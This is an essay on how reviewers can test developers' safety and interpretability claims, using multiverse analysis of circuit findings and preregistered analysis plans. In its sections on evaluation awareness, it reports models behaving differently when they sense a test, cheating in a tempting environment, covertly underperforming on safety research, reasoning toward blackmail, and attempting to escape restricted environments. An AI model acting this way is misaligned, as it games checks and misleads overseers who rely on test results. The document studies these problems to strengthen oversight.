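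The scoring rule also supports the complaint about behavior. It records that awareness appeared to influence a choice, but not whether the choice became better or worse, or by how much. A model that recognizes a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise accept, or treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. The judge also infers the influence from internal readings, so the score doesn't measure what the model would have done without the awareness. cheema finds little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size in the card. A steering experiment like the one on Mythos Preview, with numerical results, would provide both.

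Outside evidence suggests the effect can be large. peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The share of attempts in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to Mythos 5.2.

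But critics select results too. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this line because it had been the most "telling" change in an earlier experiment. On a separate programming task not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 did cheat. The experiment shows that telling the model about a behavioral test can change what it does in one environment, but it doesn't estimate how much spontaneous awareness affects Anthropic's audits.

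The card also includes findings that a company concerned only with appearances would have left out. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites a passage in which Mythos 5.2 reasons in detail about how its training method reinforces different behaviors. Mowshowitz covers other parts of the card on attempts to escape restricted computing environments, self-serving bias, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also put such a result in the summary of its earlier card for Claude Sonnet 5, where it reported significantly more verbalized evaluation awareness than in previous models.

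### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI has published evidence on the same problem, but mainly from models' behavior and written reasoning. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the evaluation was testing.

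In a further experiment, telling the model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially changed its success rate, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. This may explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line came close to revealing the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behavior.

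The study has an advantage over Anthropic's audits because it directly compares tests with real use. It needs the same careful reading, though, because its main result is convenient for a developer: it implies that safety tests make deployed models look worse than they are. The result depends on which real situations the researchers counted as comparable, and readers need an effect size and a margin of error before they can treat "no significant change" as no change.

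OpenAI also publishes reports on individual cases of misalignment. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) links to one about GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research. Such reports are unflattering and useful, but a collection of incidents has no denominator, so it can't show how often the behavior occurs. It also can't show which incidents the company decided not to write up.

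Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. It behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. Because this was research rather than a safety case for a particular release, readers can check less about any one model than they can with Anthropic's cards. But the finding matters for interpreting the 43 percent figure, because if Mythos 5.2 sometimes reacts to tests as Gemini did, some of those transcripts may show worse behavior than users would see, and others better.

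## Testing whether a conclusion survives other defensible choices

Researchers have to rerun an analysis to find out whether its result depends on one layer or one threshold. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run the same study under all reasonable specifications and report the spread of conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuits in a small language model and found that most pairs of specifications led to different claims about how the model worked.

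### How a multiverse analysis works

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated the method on the voting study that Gelman and Loken discussed. The voting researchers had also reported that single women were less religious when most fertile, while women in committed relationships were more religious. To get this result, they had to make five choices, including which days counted as fertile and whether a woman dating one partner counted as single. Steegen et al. listed reasonable options for each choice, taking them where possible from the same researchers' other papers.

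For the first of the study's two samples, this gave 180 combinations, and Steegen et al. kept 120 after removing the inconsistent ones. The published combination had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 gave a significant result. In the second sample, 88 of 210 did.

The method can also show which choice the result depends on. For social attitudes, the result was almost always significant if women dating one partner counted as single, and never if they counted as in a relationship. One of the survey's answer options was ambiguous, so a better question would help more than further analysis of the old data.

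In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed sorting the estimates from lowest to highest, plotting them as a curve, and marking below each point the choices that produced it. They ran 1,728 specifications to test a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. The marks below the curve showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices.

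Developers often report an interpretability result as a sentence, such as "the deception feature stayed inactive", which can stay the same even when the underlying number changes. Researchers therefore also need a rule, fixed in advance, for turning each result into a claim. Otherwise they could decide whether each result agrees with the published claim after seeing it.

### Mahale's test on GPT-2

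The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. Mahale argues that an explanation is worth filing only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and tools, would file something compatible. To test this, Mahale varied seven choices in an analysis of GPT-2 small, using Miller and colleagues' software and the task they had re-examined. In that task, the model must complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name.

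| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of the altered prompts | 4, for the five ablation methods that need them |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Random seed | 5 |

Every option came from a published implementation. The grid contained 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 that executed. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a claim.

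Mahale preregistered the code that turned circuits into claims. It classified each circuit by its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 percent of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 percent. Two competent analysts could therefore have told a regulator contradictory things about the same behavior in the same model.

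Mahale summarizes the spread with two numbers. The flip rate $F$ is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If $N$ specifications produce a claim, and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The modal share is the share of specifications that give the commonest claim:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

Suppose that five of ten specifications place a behavior in early layers, three in late layers and two in middle layers. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to draw one specification and then another, and the two agree in $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 28$ of them. The flip rate is therefore $1 - 28/90$, or about 0.69, and the modal share is 0.5.

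The flip rate for GPT-2 was 73.2 percent. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how many different claims were possible. The rule produced nine different claims in practice, and if all nine had been equally common, the flip rate would have been about 89 percent. With only two possible claims, it could hardly exceed 50 percent.

Under Mahale's proposed rule, a developer may file a claim at tolerance $\alpha$ only if the modal share $\pi^*$ is at least $1-\alpha$. Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent therefore require modal shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent, and the GPT-2 evidence meets none of these. Steegen et al. had said that a multiverse analysis implies no such threshold. Some cut-off is understandable because a regulator has to accept or reject a filing, but the tolerance is a policy decision that can't be derived from the statistics.

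Standardizing one choice doesn't solve the problem. If every analyst used the same evaluation metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4 percent. Standardizing any other single choice would leave it above 70 percent, and the random seed made almost no difference. Making the claims vaguer reduced flips more. The vaguest version, meant for a person affected by a decision, allowed only two possible claims. It flipped in 39.5 percent of pairs, but its modal share of 72.9 percent still fell short.

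### How circuit size inflates the flip rate

Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which must have been "early layers, distributed", since no other claim about large circuits was common enough to cover them all. That was the most common claim overall, and these circuits account for about two thirds of the specifications behind it. A circuit with nearly a third of the model's connections barely narrows down where the behavior occurs, so the contradiction between "early" and "late" is partly a difference between very large circuits and small ones.

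When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73.2 to 27.5 percent. It was 27.1 percent if the claim mentioned only the layers. This is a fairer measure of how much analysts would disagree about where the behavior is, and it still exceeds the 20 percent threshold for instability that Mahale set in advance.

However, the lower figure averages over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of their size. For circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 45 percent between circuits of equal size. The smaller circuits matter more because researchers look for circuits to find a part of the model small enough to understand.

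Size also distorted a comparison with random circuits. At fixed size, discovered circuits flipped in 27 percent of pairs and random ones in 42 percent, so circuit discovery does find something, as Mahale says. With all sizes combined, discovered circuits had the higher flip rate, 73 percent against 68 percent for random circuits of matching sizes. This happened because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the model, so they always give the same claim.

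Those large random circuits agree with one another perfectly, so a claim based on them would pass the filing rule at any tolerance, even though it would be meaningless. A developer who reports a high modal share should therefore also report what random circuits, features or directions would have scored under the same rule.

Another reason for caution is that Mahale discarded 52.3 percent of the specifications, and the losses were very uneven across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's output changes without the circuit, lost only 0.3 percent of its specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, lost 77.9 percent. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52 percent of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25 percent. The modal share might have been quite different if each metric had counted equally. Mahale disclosed the imbalance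 before fixing the plan and didn't adjust the results afterwards.

The study also covers only one task and one small, old model. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August. The results are good evidence that a claim about a circuit can depend heavily on which defensible choices a researcher makes, but they don't provide an estimate of how often those choices would reverse a claim about a feature or probe in a current model.

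### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

One possible reason for the disagreement is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data wouldn't help, because they would all fit that too.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might be running them, they found 159 perfect matches.

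Somewhat larger networks had far more explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, which may be a hopeful sign for language models, but the trend leveled off after four tasks. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models. They also point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the explanation lets people predict or control behavior. That is a reasonable defense of a deception monitor, which is useful if it catches lies, but it gives little support to a claim that the model broke a rule by accident, since under a rival explanation the model might have done so on purpose.

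Circuits may be unstable simply because researchers estimate them from limited data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the original prompts to make 100 new datasets and searched for the circuit again in each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B was 0.56. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.80.

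Changing the settings could alter the circuits much more. On one task, two circuits from Llama had an overlap of only 0.086, although each differed from the full model's answers about 20 percent of the time. The circuits' sizes partly explain the low overlap, because one had 28 connections and the other had 10, so the overlap could not have exceeded $10/28$, or about 0.36. On the task about names, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 percent of examples, so instability there may simply mean that the circuits were bad.

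Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since better estimates might remove some of the instability.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution against reading too much into such differences. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D earlier in the text must continue a later A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits, using rare words for some and common words for others. In the largest model, circuits for different kinds of words had an average overlap of only 0.37, but two circuits for the same kind of word had an overlap of 0.39, which is hardly higher. The low overlap between circuits for rare and common words is therefore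 weak evidence that the model handles them differently.

The researchers then tested the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word, and found that they helped with the other kinds 81 to 97 percent as much. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models that used different mechanisms for two versions of a task, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that the software picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation.

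If this is also true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate may only reflect which of several equivalent circuits the software picked. Mahale replies that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, and that these did not. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, but chance alone would produce nearly that much agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

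That number makes the reply look stronger than it is. The smallest circuits were right 51 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between two names. Circuits that can't do the task will agree only by chance, whatever the full model does. The largest were right about 95 percent of the time. When two circuits are almost always right, kappa depends on their few mistakes, and it can be close to zero even if they share a mechanism.

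Mahale's method for finding circuits may be part of the problem. It belongs to a family of fast approximations that Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided for their main results. On their copying task, circuits found with one of these approximations recovered 2 to 15 percent of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size found with their slower method recovered 79 to 99 percent. A better test of Mahale's reply would keep only the circuits that do the task well, then check whether the parts that differ between them are interchangeable.

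Even if many circuits implement one mechanism, a developer's claim that "the behavior is in the early layers" may describe only the circuit that the software picked. It would be safer to repeat the search and make claims only about the connections that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this as a way to find stable structure.

### Who decides which choices are defensible

Simonsohn and colleagues consider a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another, but they accept that competent researchers will still disagree. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a prominent case. One team ran a large multiverse analysis and concluded that teenagers' use of digital technology had at most a small association with their well-being. Critics built a different multiverse from the same data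 and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

A list of alternative analyses that is too long can hide a real effect. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) consider five decisions with two options each. If one option is clearly better in every case, only one of the 32 combinations (about 3 percent) is fully justified. They criticize the technology study for measuring well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items, many of them very unreliable. The full questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, but the reliability of a single item would be only about 0.14.

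The same arithmetic lets a developer game Mahale's rule. Suppose there are 40 reasonable ways to test whether a deception feature was active, and 24 find it inactive while 16 find it active. The modal share is 60 percent, which fails even at a tolerance of 20 percent. The developer could add 60 specifications with thresholds so high that the feature almost never counts as active, so that 84 of 100 find it inactive. Or the developer could call ten of the specifications that find it active unreliable and drop them, which would leave 24 of 30, or exactly 80 percent. Either change would make the claim pass. A hostile critic could just as easily pad a list to make a solid result look fragile.

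Mahale's protocol requires a citation for every option. This makes it harder to invent options, but published methods can be poor. Other researchers have shown that scores on two of the four metrics can rise without any change in the model's predictions or explanations. A citation requirement also can't expose an omission. Mahale's grid left out a defensible ablation method because the software didn't include it.

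For safety claims, a better requirement would be that each option works on known cases, for example by catching most known lies. The developer would have to test every option this way, including the favorable ones, before looking at the audit results. Del Giudice and Gangestad also recommend separating interchangeable options from those whose merits are uncertain, and treating any analysis of the uncertain ones as exploratory.

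Someone other than the developer could also draw up the list of defensible options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes collecting them from a wider group. This would suit closed models, since outside researchers can propose layers, thresholds and prompt sets without seeing activations. A developer could still run the whole analysis and leave it out of the report, a form of selective reporting that Rohrer and colleagues also foresee.

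Counting specifications as votes also risks what Rohrer and colleagues call an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. Specifications aren't independent, and some are better than others. This matters especially when a developer claims that something was absent. At a tolerance of 5 percent, one specification in twenty could find an active deception feature, and the developer could still file "no deception feature was active" under Mahale's rule. If the specifications that find the feature are the ones that best detect known lies, they should outweigh the rest.

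A large multiverse will also produce some false alarms by chance, so a reviewer needs to see what the contradicting specifications have in common. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that the usual graphs make this difficult because they draw attention to the estimates rather than the choices behind them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which reanalyzes published papers using multiverses, simplifies the display by marking below each curve only the three choices that most often overturn the published result.

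### What to ask for when only the developer can run the analysis

A reviewer without access to the model can still influence which specifications the developer runs. The developer would first declare the list of options and the rule for turning results into claims. The reviewer would add any missing options, then pick specifications at random from the full list. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random subset when the list is too long to run in full. Having the reviewer pick the subset also prevents the developer from running only the favorable specifications.

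If as few as 60 options picked at random from the list all give the same conclusion, that is fairly strong evidence that more than 95 percent of the listed options do, by the same calculation as for clean transcripts. The sample provides no evidence about options that nobody listed.

The compute required depends on which choices the reviewer wants to vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for circuits in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so a developer could reasonably refuse to run a full grid of circuit searches on a much larger model. But Mahale got 15,840 specifications from 1,320 searches by applying different metrics and size thresholds to each search. For a probe or feature, a developer can store the activations once and then vary the activation threshold, pooling and outcome metric with little extra compute. Training new dictionaries takes much more.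 A reviewer could ask for every combination of the choices that need little compute, plus a second dictionary size and a second training seed.

The reviewer should ask for a table that lists the choices, numerical result and claim for each specification. The table should include specifications that crashed or produced no result, with these failures totaled for each option, since uneven losses like Mahale's can change which claim is most common. Each row should also show how well the specification detects known cases and how a random feature or direction scores under it. If the analysis itself determines a quantity such as circuit size, the developer should report both the overall flip rate and the rate with that quantity held fixed.

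If the developer refuses, outside researchers can run a similar analysis on an open model with public dictionaries or verbalizers. Their results wouldn't settle a claim about the closed model, but they could show which two or three choices most often change the conclusion. The reviewer could then ask the developer to vary only those.

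## Fixing the analysis plan before the results are known

Preregistration requires the developer to commit to an analysis plan before seeing the results and to report any departures from it, whereas a multiverse analysis involves running many of the possible analyses. A reviewer with both the preregistered plan and the report can compare them item by item.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether suppressing evaluation awareness makes misbehavior more common, and plans to count a transcript as misbehavior if a judge model scores it 6 or higher out of 10. In 2,000 transcripts without suppression and 2,000 with it, the count rises from 60 to 90. With a cut-off of 7, it rises only from 35 to 40. A system card that reported only the second pair of numbers would be accurate, but its readers couldn't tell that the cut-off had changed. A reviewer with the plan could see that change, and could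 also see whether the developer had replaced misbehavior with a narrower outcome such as deception, added a feature that wasn't on the original list, or dropped a prompt set.

### A plan for one claim

When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, misbehavior rose by an amount it called "modest". Suppose a developer wants to make the firmer claim that suppressing evaluation awareness in its next model raises misbehavior by less than 2 percentage points. Its analysis plan might look like this.

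| Item | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The released model, with no substitute |
| Directions | Three directions, which attached code calculates from attached pairs of prompts |
| Layer and strength | Every layer, at −0.1 |
| Prompts | 2,000 scenarios that nobody has used for exploration, each run once with steering and once without |
| Outcome | Share of transcripts that a named judge model, using an attached prompt, scores 6 or higher out of 10 for misbehavior |
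| Check on the steering | No verdict unless evaluation awareness falls by at least half |
| Exclusions | Crashed runs only; no verdict if more than 1 percent of steered answers are garbled |
| Evidence for the claim | A 95 percent interval for the increase that lies entirely below 2 points |
| Evidence against the claim | An interval that lies entirely above 2 points |
| Deviations | A dated entry for each, with the reason and what the researchers had already seen |

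The steering settings come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors steered at every layer with the difference in activations between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. A strength of 1 is the average size of an activation at the middle layer. The model's answers generally stayed coherent at a strength of 0.1 in either direction.

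The same audit shows why the plan needs a check on the steering. On six of nine alignment tests, Opus 4.6 showed almost no evaluation awareness even without steering, so suppressing that awareness could hardly change anything. A developer who ran only those six tests could truthfully report that suppression made no difference. The scenarios should therefore come from types of tests where earlier snapshots showed clear awareness.

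The developer also has to decide in advance how to measure awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 readings suggested a test. They call this rule arbitrary and recommend it only for comparisons, so the plan requires a relative fall. On a blackmail test, the rule detected less awareness than the model had openly written, because 50 tokens out of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. Counting written awareness as well would be sensible.

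If the validity check fails, the developer learns nothing about the claim and should report that. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, does this. It separately lists the registered predictions that couldn't be scored because a validity check failed, and never counts them as passes or failures.

The verdict depends on an interval. If $p_0$ is the misbehavior rate without steering, $p_1$ the rate with steering, and $n$ the number of runs of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the increase is roughly

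$$p_1 - p_0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 runs of each kind, it would work out as follows.

| Cases without steering | Cases with steering | Increase in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | Supports the claim |
| 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Inconclusive |
| 60 | 130 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 4.8 | Counts against the claim |

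In the middle row, steering clearly increased misbehavior, but the increase could be above or below 2 points. With only 50 runs of each kind and two cases of misbehavior in each set, the measured increase would be zero. The interval would run from about −7.7 to 7.7 points, so the verdict would again be inconclusive.

If the true rate is 3 percent with or without steering, the developer needs about 1,530 runs in each condition for a 90 percent chance of a favorable verdict. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) includes a similar calculation in its registered plan. A pilot showed that the study needed about 90 observations per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as its margin, and the researchers collected 240.

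The developer also has to fix the margin in advance. Otherwise, a developer who saw an interval ending at 2.7 points could decide that only an increase of 3 points would matter. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares two ways of training a model to recognize unsafe prompts, also used a margin of 2 points, set before any run. That margin may be too wide for a rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 0.5 percent of transcripts without steering, a rise to 2.4 percent would be nearly fivefold but still within the margin. A reviewer should raise any objection to the margin before the runs, when nobody knows which margin would favor the developer.

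### Showing that the plan came first

Developers have good reasons not to publish a plan immediately. Test scenarios could end up in training data, and some plans would describe security weaknesses. Developers can still register these plans. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) points out that researchers can keep a registered plan private until they finish the study.

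Another option is to publish only a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. When the developer shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. The developer should add random characters to the file before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise guess the wording of a short plan and test the guess.

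A matching hash shows that the plan hasn't changed, but not when it was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that its plan was frozen at 09:16 on October 26, 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' own private repository records the time. A developer should send the hash to someone outside the company on the day it freezes the plan.

A public registry can confirm when a plan was filed, but not when the experiments began. The plan for *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) went to one such registry, the Open Science Framework, on August 13. The earliest run in the results file is dated August 24, but that date comes from the researcher's own records. A dishonest researcher could run an experiment in July, register it in August and run it again. The template in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*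 (2026) asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that this can't guarantee honesty, but argues that it makes a violation more damaging to the researcher's reputation.

A registered plan is more convincing if the runs could not have happened before it was registered. A developer can register the plan before the final snapshot has finished training, so the model doesn't yet exist. The plan would specify "the released model", and the developer would add a hash of its weights later. Reviewers can also withhold the test scenarios until they receive the plan. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of conflicts between Chinese laws, used the hash of its registered plan to set its random seeds, so the researchers could not pick seeds that favored their results.

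If plans are private, a dishonest researcher could also register several, as van Miltenburg and colleagues warn. A developer might file five plans with five different cut-offs and reveal only the one that worked. A single outside body, such as an evaluator or a government institute, could prevent this by keeping all of the developer's plans for a release and telling the reviewer how many there are.

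Nobody should edit a frozen plan, even to correct it. Two of the plans behind *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* still open with the words "Draft, not frozen", because deleting them would have changed the hash. The researchers recorded corrections in separate notes and labeled analyses they added later as post hoc. The microcontroller study's researcher also left the original plan unchanged, and after reading the registered results, filed a second plan for exploratory work before running any of it.

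### What registration changed in other fields

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8 percent) found a benefit.

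Registration may not explain the whole drop, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it was the cause. Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. But they also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had significant positive results on cardiovascular outcomes other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

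In psychology, some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Besides fixing the analysis, the format removes the journal's incentive to reject a disappointing result, which may also contribute to the gap.

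Preregistration without that commitment has a weaker record. Other psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. On average, 69 percent of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. The comparison therefore doesn't show that preregistration leads to more null results, although Vaccaro cites it as evidence of that. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. For a developer, the equivalent of a registered report would be a promise to publish the result of every registered test. A reviewer should ask for that promise along with the plan.

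Registration also does little good if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They accepted any change that the paper declared, but 58 of the trials still had discrepancies that required a correction. The papers correctly reported only 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

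Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. Three of the five journals published a total of 23 letters, and the other two published none. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. The researchers had found that the comparison took one to seven hours per trial. For one trial, they found that two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed a different set of planned outcomes.

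All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, so a developer's general promise to follow its plans should carry little weight. A reviewer can make checking easier by asking the developer for a table that pairs each item in the plan with the place in the report where its result appears. The table would make it easy to find planned items that were not reported and reported results that were not in the plan.

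### Whether preregistration suits interpretability

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have already debated most of the likely objections to preregistration. When van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed it for NLP in 2021, they found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between two invented philosophers that gives more space to the case against.

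One of their objections is that much of the best work is exploratory. Researchers studying a multilingual model, for example, found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures, and they could hardly have predicted such findings. Interpretability is at least as exploratory. Nobody could have planned Anthropic's discovery that malformed training data made Claude answer in Russian.

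The usual reply is to separate exploratory analysis, which looks for a hypothesis, from confirmatory analysis, which uses fresh data to test a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Exploration needs no plan, but a developer that explores hundreds of features and then makes a safety claim about one of them should test that claim on prompts it has not used.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) shows why fresh data matters. This interpretability study, which had a preregistered set of interventions, repeated 102 of its experiments on a second collection of text and found that a pattern involving line breaks was specific to the first. In an audit, holding out a random tenth of the prompts would be too easy a test because many scenarios are variations on the same story. Holding out whole kinds of scenario would be better.

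Søgaard and colleagues also argue that researchers can run private pilots before registering a plan. They imagine the Greek physician Hippocrates examining ten soldiers and noticing that memory loss occurs with head injuries, but cold-heartedness doesn't occur with heart trouble. He then registers only the hypothesis about the brain. The registered test succeeds, and he never reports the other one.

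Undisclosed pilot studies are a bigger problem with language models than with people. A psychologist who repeats a pilot recruits new participants, who may respond differently. A developer who reruns the same prompts on the same snapshot will get much the same answer, so a pilot on those prompts reveals the study's result in advance. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a disclosure of how many prompts and models the researchers tried. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know. If the study uses new prompts and a new snapshot, researchers can still hide failed ideas by not disclosing their pilots, but the pilots can't guarantee that the study will succeed.

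Release schedules make preregistration difficult, because the final snapshot may exist for only a few weeks before release. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest registering machine learning studies in two stages. Researchers fix the question, data and measure of success before training a model, then fix the remaining details before using the test data. A developer could register the claim, outcome and margin first, use earlier snapshots to choose the directions and strength, and register those choices before the final snapshot exists.

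The final tests can be quick. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* registered its plan on July 3, 2026, and finished all 960 runs and their grading by the next day. A developer could also reuse most of one release's plan for the next.

Hofman and colleagues tried their procedure with six doctoral students, who had to predict teenage depression from survey answers. Several students left choices open, such as how to fill in missing values, until the researchers reminded them to commit. When asked what they would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data, three described steps such as changing the model and testing it again on the same data, which would have inflated the final score. Answers from six students to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, although the students had just used the procedure. It would be safer for someone outside the development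 team to keep the test prompts.

The students' open choices also show the problem with vague plans. A plan "to examine whether evaluation-awareness features affect behavior" would allow almost any analysis. A reviewer can ask whether two competent people following the plan independently would get the same number. Attaching the analysis code removes most of the ways their results could differ. When a choice does depend on early results, Vaccaro recommends writing the rule in advance. For example, the plan could say that the developer will switch to a named backup set if fewer than 20 percent of the scenarios trigger evaluation awareness on an earlier snapshot.

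Søgaard and colleagues also point out that a researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it works, but would have to try every setting to show that it doesn't help. The same problem applies to developers' claims that something is absent. Under the sample plan, a favorable verdict would cover only three directions at one strength on one set of scenarios, and a different way of suppressing awareness might still raise misbehavior. Preregistering a list of specifications, as Mahale did for the GPT-2 study, would support a broader claim.

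Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only where society can tolerate little risk, such as in legal or medical systems. They think most research in their field doesn't need it because mistakes do little harm and other researchers can quickly correct them. By that reasoning, a developer's safety claims are strong candidates for preregistration, because a false reassurance could contribute to the release of a dangerous model and outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a closed model's activations.

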